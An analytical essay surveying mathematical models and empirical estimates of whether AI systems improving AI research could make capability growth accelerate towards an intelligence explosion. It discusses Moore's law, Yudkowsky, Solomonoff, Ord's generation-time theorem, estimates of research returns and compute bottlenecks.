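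The 55 years, though, come from measuring quality in years of research, which makes human progress a straight line by definition. If researchers had been doubling the quality of their software every eighteen months, a machine that matched them would also double it every eighteen months. The post's more useful point is that a machine that matches the researchers only keeps up their pace, and an explosion requires more than that.

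### Whether the schedule can last

David Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and reach human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will then accelerate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks even sustained exponential growth is a strong assumption that needs strong evidence, because many things grow quickly for a while and then stop. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the projections he cites show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

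His best evidence is that steady growth has required more and more research effort, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors, meaning the growth rate per unit of research effort, fell eighteen-fold. Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more people and money into it. If the effort had stayed at its 1971 level and all else were equal, a two-year doubling time would have lengthened to about 36 years.

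Thorstad adds that if one part of the process resists speeding up, that is enough to slow all of it, and that chips are running into limits on heat and on the size of atoms. He also asks what quantity is supposed to be growing. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he finds implausible.

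Thorstad also criticizes the positive arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that small differences in a designer's ability lead to large differences in what gets designed. His example compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invented nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but worse at designing machines, so the example also doesn't tie design ability to intelligence.

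This argument gives strong reason to think that growth needs explaining, but weaker reason to think that it will stop. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, at least for certain kinds of computer work. Falling research productivity also leaves open what happens if machines supply the extra effort. Thorstad replies, correctly, that the problems get harder whoever works on them, but that doesn't settle whether the effort or the difficulty would grow faster.

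### An explosion without Moore's law

In their 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon explicitly decline to assume that Moore's law will continue, that technological trends are exponential, or even that progress in AI is accelerating. Their argument starts once a machine with roughly human ability exists, and it rests on the advantages software has over people. The machine's owners can copy its software onto every suitable computer they have, run it faster on better hardware, and edit it and test the result. The copies can then work on AI research.

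If the first such program needs only a thousandth of the hardware its developer owns, the developer could run a thousand copies almost immediately, even if chips never improved again. On the eighteen-month schedule, that increase would take fifteen years. The later the software arrives, the bigger the jump, because more hardware has accumulated. But a thousand copies are a larger workforce, not a mind with a thousand times the capacity. To reach superintelligence, the copies would still have to find improvements, and all of Thorstad's objections apply to that search. The argument also gives no doubling time, so we can't tell from it whether the explosion takes a month or a century.

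Yudkowsky used Moore's law to attack the fixed schedule, in a partly hypothetical argument with Kurzweil that Alexander recounts. He imagined minds that run a million times as fast as human ones, so that a year of thought takes 31 seconds and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing passes in under 21 hours. He argued that such minds wouldn't need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips, because that was how long a certain number of human engineers, thinking at human speed, needed for the job. Dividing by a million gives 47 seconds, though Alexander notes that at such speeds other inputs would limit progress, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory.

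Christiano accepts that AI will help to build better AI and that growth will eventually run away. But he argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so the doubling time should start to shrink while AI is still unimpressive at research.

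## Models in which the doubling time shrinks

When the doubling time is fixed, human engineers improve computers at human speed, however fast the computers become. The simplest way to make the doubling time shrink is to suppose that the engineers run on the computers they improve.

### Eighteen months, then nine

Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every eighteen months, and that software which works exactly as well and as fast as they do takes over the job. Its first doubling takes eighteen months. It then moves to the new computers, which run it twice as fast, so the next eighteen months' worth of work takes nine months by the calendar. The doubling after that takes four and a half. The total comes to

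18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + ... = 36 months

Each term uses up half of the time still left before the 36-month mark, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards | Total time | Total time on a fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 2 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 9 months | 4 | 2.25 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 8 | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
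| 10 | about a day | 1,024 | 3 years less a day | 15 years |
| 20 | about 90 seconds | 1,048,576 | 3 years less 90 seconds | 30 years |

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, used the eighteen-month version. Everyone in his imagined economy, including the engineers, is an upload, a human mind copied into software. He pointed out that the history of computing fits two laws equally well. Chips may improve with calendar time or with the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. People have always thought at about the same speed, so the two laws have always matched, but they would differ if the researchers sped up.

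Let y be the amount of time the researchers have experienced. If computer speed grows as e^y, and the researchers' clock runs at the speed of their computers, then

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches the constant C. With a doubling time of eighteen months, this takes 2.2 years. The series takes three years because its researchers move to faster machines only after each doubling is complete, while in the equation they speed up continuously.

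Setbacks would also pass quickly. If chips stopped improving for ten years of research time, researchers who ran 64 times as fast as people would get through the stall in 57 days. Yudkowsky stressed that none of this was realistic. He meant it to show how much a growth curve changes when the output of the work feeds back into it.

He had published an earlier version in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay from 1996 that started from a doubling time of two years and so reached infinity after four. (The premise met resistance immediately. On a mailing list that November, Eugene Leitl (1996) denied that computer power doubled every two years, on the grounds that memory bandwidth was hardly rising.)

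The idea is at least a decade older. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, described a version in which the artificial researchers become more numerous instead of faster. In Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and c = 1 is the human community alone. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

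dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

The 0.173 makes x double every four years when c is 1. Once the machines match the human community, c is 2 and x doubles every two years. Solomonoff set x to 1 at the start, so R = 1 means spending enough each year, at the starting prices, to buy a second community. He calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.6 years at that rate, 11.1 years at a tenth of it and 21.5 years at a hundredth. His equations give about a tenth of a year less in each case than he calculated. Spending a hundred times less delays the outcome by only 17 years because most of the growth in c comes from falling prices.

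He guessed that the hardware for one human-level machine cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of them would cost $100 billion that year and $100 million in 2025. With a budget of $10 million a year from then on, the infinity would arrive in about 2036. He didn't believe in it because, he wrote, such a result in science usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. He expected instead that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within the eleven years after 2025.

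### Faster minds and better minds

In all these models, the researchers get faster or more numerous, but they don't have to get smarter. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. A speed explosion combines the regular doubling of processor speed with machines that do the designing, as in the halving series. In an intelligence explosion, which is Good's idea, each machine designs a more intelligent one. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, whether or not it comes with a speed explosion or an infinity.

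In his version of Good's argument, a machine that is better than people at design can produce one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the original machine, its successor will therefore be more intelligent than it is, and the same reasoning applies to the successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

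Intelligence can increase with every machine and still stay below a fixed limit if the steps shrink fast enough. Chalmers later called the assumption that the steps don't shrink the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal proportional increase in the intelligence of what the designer can create. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the 25th is more than ten times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

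The argument also doesn't specify how long each step takes. If each machine takes eighteen months, those 25 steps take more than 37 years, which is much slower than the fixed schedule of the doubling-mind argument. A speed explosion could shorten this to far less time. But speed alone produces a team that does a million years of work in a year and is no more capable of an original idea than it was at the start. Yudkowsky considered this a serious limitation of his own example. He noted that a chimp's skull has about a quarter of the capacity of a human one, yet a chimp cannot do in four years what a person does in one.

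### The growth exponent

A single equation covers fixed, lengthening and shrinking doubling times. Ord shows how to get it from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress, since they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. If L stays constant, A grows more slowly than an exponential.

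Now let AI do the research, and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. A developer with an amount of compute C then has a research workforce of L = C × A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives A^λ × A^(1−β) on the right. If C is constant, everything else folds into one constant k:

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

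The growth exponent p is above 1 when λ is larger than β, meaning the extra labour from better software more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of improving it. Ord notes that this is strictly a model of an explosion in labour, since A measures efficiency, not intelligence.

To see what p does, set A to 1 at the start and k to 0.462 a year, so that every case begins at the growth rate of an eighteen-month doubling. The solution is

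A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

except at p = 1, where it becomes e^(kt).

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 174 |
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 7.4 | goes to infinity |
| 20 | 32 | 10,300 | no value |

At p = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before, and the first three last about 22, 30 and 43 months. At p = 1.5, each takes 29 percent less time, and the first three last about 15, 11 and 8 months. A machine that starts at a thousandth of human level would reach human level after 133 years at p = 0.5, 15 years at p = 1 and 4.2 years at p = 1.5. Yet after the first year the three curves are within about 12 percent of each other, and METR's uncertainty about the time horizon of a single model is many times larger than that.

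The date of the singularity comes from adding up the time that each small gain takes. At level A, a gain of dA takes dA/(kA^p) years. For p above 1, these times get short so quickly that the total from A = 1 to infinity is finite:

t* = 1 / ((p − 1)k)

This puts the singularity 2.2 years away at p = 2, 4.3 years away at p = 1.5, 22 years away at p = 1.1, and 216 years away at p = 1.01. Yudkowsky's sped-up engineers are the case p = 2, because the rate at which speed grows depends on speed twice, once through the technology and once through the engineers. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) reaches the same result and remarks that the singularity moves further into the future as p approaches 1 but disappears only when p reaches 1.

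Like the doubling time, p depends partly on the scale. If someone measures the same progress by the square of A, a p of 1.5 becomes 1.25, but raising A to a positive power cannot move p from one side of 1 to the other.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's equations

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) models feedback between the world's knowledge, W, and computer speed, V. Each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a constant rate, then V = e^t, which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, V goes to infinity in a finite time. If people and computers both add knowledge, V follows a curve close to Moore's law for a long time and then bends upwards to a singularity.

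He considered V = e^W too optimistic, because new inventions often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. So he tried weaker relationships to find out when the singularity would disappear. Growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but to his surprise, there is still a singularity if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge. Modest assumptions could produce the square, for example that each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

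Hal Finney, another participant in the debates of the time, had derived similar mathematics. In a message quoted by Hanson (1999), he objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, since returns would diminish (Jones's β) and more computers would be harder to coordinate (Jones's λ).

Ray Kurzweil proposed a model in which the doubling time shrinks without growth reaching infinity in finite time. His appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) starts with computer power proportional to knowledge and the growth of knowledge proportional to computer power, which gives exponential growth, the case p = 1. He then adds resources for computing that themselves grow exponentially, so the growth rate also rises exponentially and the result is double-exponential growth. He believed the data showed this pattern, with computer power doubling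 every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he was writing.

He also derived the double exponential from a network effect. The value of a network to each user, he reckoned, grows with the logarithm of its size, which gives a growth equation of the form

dA/dt = kA(1 + ln A)

Starting from 1 at the same initial rate as before, A reaches about 210 after four years. The column for p = 1.5 has only reached 174 by then, but it becomes infinite four months later. The double exponential always stays finite, though after twenty years it has about 4,500 digits. Kurzweil knew that any p above 1 would produce a singularity, and he rejected such values because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy.

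His reading of the data has not held up well for hardware, since the decline in computing prices later slowed. Growth in training compute did accelerate, but mostly because of bigger budgets and longer training runs, which don't require feedback from machine intelligence.

### Engineers who use computers

Chip engineers have worked with computers for decades, and faster chips help them design the next ones. If that counts as feedback, the growth described by Moore's law already included it, and the doubling time stayed steady.

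In *Singularity*, posted to a mailing list in September 1998, Hanson (1998) criticized the halving series. He argued that if Yudkowsky meant that hardware improves in proportion to all human thinking, it should have improved as the population grew, but for most of history there were no computers to improve. If Yudkowsky meant only the thinking done in hardware research, doubling times should have fallen as the field hired more people, and Hanson didn't think they had. He also doubted that having many computer researchers in 1700 would have achieved much.

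In a reply the same day, Damien Sullivan (1998) argued that engineers already had help from computers. They used one chip to lay out and simulate a faster one, which then helped with the next, and he doubted that anyone could build the chips of the time without their predecessors. He agreed that machines might eventually take over the rest of the work, but saw no reason why growth should then be explosive instead of exponential.

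Yudkowsky replied that he had offered the series to illustrate positive feedback, not as a plausible scenario, and that nothing justified assuming an endless eighteen-month doubling time (Yudkowsky, 1998). He defended it as a lower bound because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence itself. Hanson objected that a scenario that leaves out some sources of growth is not a lower bound if it is too optimistic about the ones it includes. That objection seems logically sound to me, whatever one thinks of the conclusion.

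Yudkowsky gave a better answer to Sullivan in 2008, when he asked what would happen if someone changed the engineers' computers. He guessed that chips would double every seventeen months instead of every eighteen if Intel's engineers had sealed machines from ten years in the future, and every nineteen months if their machines were ten years old. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, hardware from six doublings ahead would speed up their progress 64-fold. He compared Intel to a man who buys one bond and spends the interest, so that his wealth doesn't compound.

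A commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines, at a cost that would be negligible for the company. Neither worked at a chip company, so the seventeen-month figure remains a guess.

The guess implies a growth exponent, p. Ten years of eighteen-month doublings make computers about a hundred times faster. If that speedup shortens the doubling time only from eighteen months to seventeen, p is about 1.012 and the singularity is 175 years away. So Sullivan was right that the loop existed, but Yudkowsky could still be right that it was too weak for anyone to notice.

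Hanson's point about the number of researchers is harder to dismiss, because each doubling needed more work than the last. According to figures that Thorstad cites, semiconductor research effort had to rise 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to sustain a two-year doubling time, or about 14 percent per doubling. If the same were true of the software engineers in the halving series, their second doubling would take 10.3 months instead of 9, and the whole series would take three and a half years instead of three. Difficulty rising at that pace would hardly matter to researchers who double in speed each time. But the calculation assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, and much of the historical effort went into laboratories and equipment that faster minds would still have needed.

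### Resistance to improvement

Bostrom expresses the same contest as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence I grows is

dI/dt = O / R

where O is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses this to show how much depends on R. If a system contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence, with some outside help, then O = aI + b. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall counts this as an intelligence explosion, although its doubling time approaches a constant.

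If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, so that R = cI + d, then b and d become negligible as I grows, and the growth rate settles at a/c, a fixed amount of intelligence per year. With the starting growth rate used for the table above and no outside help, the system would be about 10 times as intelligent after twenty years, compared with 10,300 times under constant recalcitrance. The doubling time can keep shrinking only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises or effort grows faster than intelligence.

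Benthall also argues that recalcitrance is high, at least for prediction, which he considers essential to most intelligent work. He models a predictor that starts with prior beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and updates them by Bayes's rule as data arrive. It can make its updates more accurate only until they follow the rule exactly, and it can calculate faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to pick better prior beliefs without data, because prior beliefs are by definition what it has before learning anything. Its remaining way to improve is to get better data, which has to come from the outside world.

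This is a good argument against the idea that a program could become superintelligent by rewriting its own code without getting more hardware or data. It has little bearing on AI systems whose developers keep buying hardware and collecting data for them. The limits could also be far above current abilities. A perfect Bayesian update is a ceiling on accuracy, but Benthall gives no reason to think that people or present machines are near it.

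### What a reactor does with its neutrons

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) centers on the question of what Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI puts some of its thinking into improving itself, which gives it more or better thinking to invest. He introduces the problem with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

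Each neutron in the pile could split an atom and release more neutrons. If each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction died away. When the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod, the average rose to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. They shut the reaction down after 28 minutes, when the level had doubled 14 times and grown by a factor of about 16,000.

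Doubling took two minutes only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, after further radioactive decay. The prompt neutrons alone had a multiplication factor of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If they had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast, with the same return on each neutron. Fermi knew this because he understood what happened inside the pile. Someone who added bricks and only extended the graph of earlier readings would not have known when to stop.

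Yudkowsky says he does not expect an intelligence explosion to resemble a reactor, but he uses the multiplication factor to sort opinions about AI. People who expect a factor below one think that returns are logarithmic. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back ln(1,000), or 6.9078 units, and reinvesting those along with the original 1,000 raises the return only to 6.9146, where it stays. A factor slightly above one corresponds to the steady growth of the world economy, and Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. On this view, AI would gradually speed up that growth, perhaps until the economy's doubling time was between a month and a year, but no single system would contribute much of the total.

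Yudkowsky argues for a factor well above one. He says that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce each substantial gain in intelligence, and that people have never been able to spend the profits of their inventions on larger or faster brains. An AI could improve itself, perhaps by rewriting its software or renting more computers within days, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He admits that his account of evolution is greatly oversimplified, and the effort evolution needed may be a poor guide to what an engineer would need. A constant factor, even a large one, gives a constant doubling time, so the reactor becomes a model of super-exponential growth only if the reaction can raise its own factor or shorten the time between rounds.

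### How long one round takes

Differential equations treat the feedback as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Developers have to train a new model, or wait for a new chip, before it can help develop the next one. In his August 2026 paper, Ord calls the length of each round the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

A system that starts with finite capability and gains a finite amount each round still has finite capability after any finite number of rounds, however large the gains. It can therefore reach infinite capability by a certain date only if it completes infinitely many rounds before then, which requires the generation times to add up to a finite total. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, as in the halving series, have a finite total, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, even though they also shrink towards zero. Ord calls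 this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

The gains must also add up without limit, which is a much weaker requirement, because each gain can be smaller than the last. Ord's theorem is that a singularity occurs if and only if both conditions hold, so exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. For example, if generation times fall as 1/n, where n is the number of the round, there is no singularity even if capability A is multiplied by 2^A every round. If generation times fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, a singularity occurs even if each round adds only 1/n to capability.

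A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough. The table compares the halving series with a loop whose rounds each last eighteen months and multiply capability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536.

| Round | Doubling time in both loops | Halving series: capability | Halving series: time elapsed | Fixed rounds: capability | Fixed rounds: time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 2 | 18 months | 2 | 18 months |
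| 2 | 9 months | 4 | 27 months | 8 | 36 months |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 8 | 31.5 months | 128 | 54 months |
| 4 | 2.25 months | 16 | 33.8 months | 32,768 | 72 months |
| 5 | 1.1 months | 32 | 34.9 months | 2.1 billion | 90 months |

The halving series and the loop with fixed-length rounds have the same doubling time in each round. The loop is ahead after the same number of rounds, but only the halving series reaches infinity, at 36 months.

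Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, within seconds. But a better scaffold does little if the model stays the same, so he expects such gains to run out quickly. Improving the way developers train models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips takes decades. Faster research might shorten each of these times considerably, but probably not below some minimum.

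If generation times have a minimum and each round improves capability by a constant proportion, growth starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once they reach the minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, capability levels off as the system approaches some limit. Ord finds this course quite plausible. The limit might be the best possible intelligence, but it might equally be what one kind of chip or algorithm can do, or what the available training data contain, so different explosions may end at different levels of capability.

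Removing the singularity from the model may make little practical difference. Suppose that the halving series runs as before until a round would take less than a month, and that every round from then on takes exactly one month. Four years after the start, capability is about 260,000 times its original level, against 6.3 times on the fixed schedule. The theorem concerns what happens in the limit, but hardly anyone who uses these models expects a real system to reach infinity. The length of the shortest round and the gain from each round are what matter to people living through it. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would be easier to measure than intelligence. He also warns that research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve, since a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every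 year.

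## Whether AI research is shortening its own doubling time

If AI research ran ten times faster, people would notice. A doubling time that has only begun to shrink is much harder to see, so economists try to measure the feedback itself instead of waiting for the curve to bend. Most of them start from Jones's equation, in which λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the doubling time shrinks if λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this condition as

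r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β.

Suppose a company's AI researchers take a year to double the total research ever done on their own software. The next doubling requires twice as much work.

- If r is 2, efficiency has doubled twice, so the same chips now run four times as many researchers. They do twice the work in six months, and the doubling after that takes three.
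- If r is 0.5, efficiency has risen only 1.41-fold. Twice the work now takes 1.41 years, and the doubling after that takes two.

At exactly 1, the workforce and the work both double, and every round takes a year. (The example leaves out duplicated work.)

Published estimates of r are closer to 1, where the effect is weak. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, which makes r 1.25. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 5 percent less time than the one before, and the tenth takes 39 percent less time than the first. With the same λ and an r of 0.83, the tenth takes 67 percent longer than the first. The first few doublings would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

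### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research that went into it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this and more elaborate methods to several kinds of software. Its chess data come from Stockfish, an open-source program updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Efficiency can be measured by how much less computation newer versions need to reach the same playing strength. Much of the gain came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers added neural networks.

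Research effort is harder to measure. For chess, it could mean the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. A small group often grows faster because it starts from a lower base, so the narrow definition gives a lower r. Either count might also leave out the computing power used for experiments. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of effort predicted progress significantly better than ignoring effort. They quote earlier economists who wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and nobody knew whose research to count.

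Other estimates of r followed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published two more estimates through Epoch AI in 2025. Tadepalli (2026) compares them all with his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

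| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

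Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range is entirely above 1. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these are not six separate investigations. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and the earlier one by Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates.

### Whether experiments run short of compute

An r above 1 is enough only if research consists entirely of thinking. AI researchers also test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

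How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Taxis and drivers have a σ near 0, since extra drivers are useless without extra taxis. If σ is above 1 in AI research, enough thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by picking better ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what acceleration requires in each case.

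| σ | Condition for acceleration on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of compute in research |
| Below 1 | Ideas must get easier to find |

If compute has a weight of one half, the middle row requires an r above 2, which is higher than any central estimate in the earlier table. Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

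To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded as compute got cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their basic model put σ at 2.58, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the relative price of compute was associated with about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. That would make compute and labour good substitutes.

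Their other model accounts for larger AI models needing larger experiments by counting how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company can run. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the model that counts experiments, this assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance, and they admit that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time. The evidence for a bottleneck is therefore the weaker of the two results. But they point out that adding training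 compute to the regression changed its estimate, which should not have happened if the basic model were correct.

How much limited compute slows AI research also depends a lot on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment. A constant factor like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of experiments they can run stays fixed while the number of researchers grows. AI researchers could ease it if they kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

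### Fifteen percent per point

The estimates so far describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI already contributes enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or people. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
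- The response of capability to efficiency is about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of efficiency, or 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e.
- The response of research effort to capability is how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point. Almost no direct evidence exists for this.

The product passes 1 if the last quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make the company's research 15 percent more productive. (The index has no true zero, but the calculation uses only differences between scores.)

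For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

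They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it applies only to the work that people do. One estimate of the cost of training models suggests that staff account for a third of research effort. If so, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

Other inputs could push the result the other way. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 paper, but a 2026 estimate puts the improvement at tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent would exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

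So the conclusion that the loop is still too weak is plausible but far from certain. Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the feedback is getting stronger. An average over 16 points would not show that, because the latest point may be worth much more than the first.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, acceleration might be brief. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. Some individual improvements are also tightly limited. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

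Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where results can be tested quickly, without improving as much at work that is hard to check. The feedback would be real, but it would not produce the mind in the thought experiment, whose abilities all rise together.

In another, slower loop, better AI earns money that buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled such loops across the economy in an April 2026 working paper. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their calibration, so it doesn't show whether AI research could keep accelerating with a growing budget.

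### Delays in the loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback with a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease. It equals

(gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / increase in difficulty

Suppose a small improvement in AI could make later research 3 percent more productive, but half of that gain is lost in testing, training and release. If the same improvement leaves the remaining problems 1 percent harder, the reproduction number is the remaining 1.5 percent gain divided by that 1 percent, or 1.5. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if this number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1.

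The delay before an improvement helps with further research doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1, but it limits how fast the gains can build up. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay, the extra progress can double no faster than about every 10 months, however many researchers a company adds. With a three-month delay, the limit is about every 5 months. The delay plays much the same role as Ord's generation time, though Burtsev is concerned with how quickly self-sustaining feedback becomes noticeable, not with whether growth reaches infinity.

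He simulated several strengths of feedback with a six-month delay. Without feedback, the model reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of work, in 24 years, a figure he chose to match expert surveys. The reproduction number changes during a simulation, so the table gives its peak.

| Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
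|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| About 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| About 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| About 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| About 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

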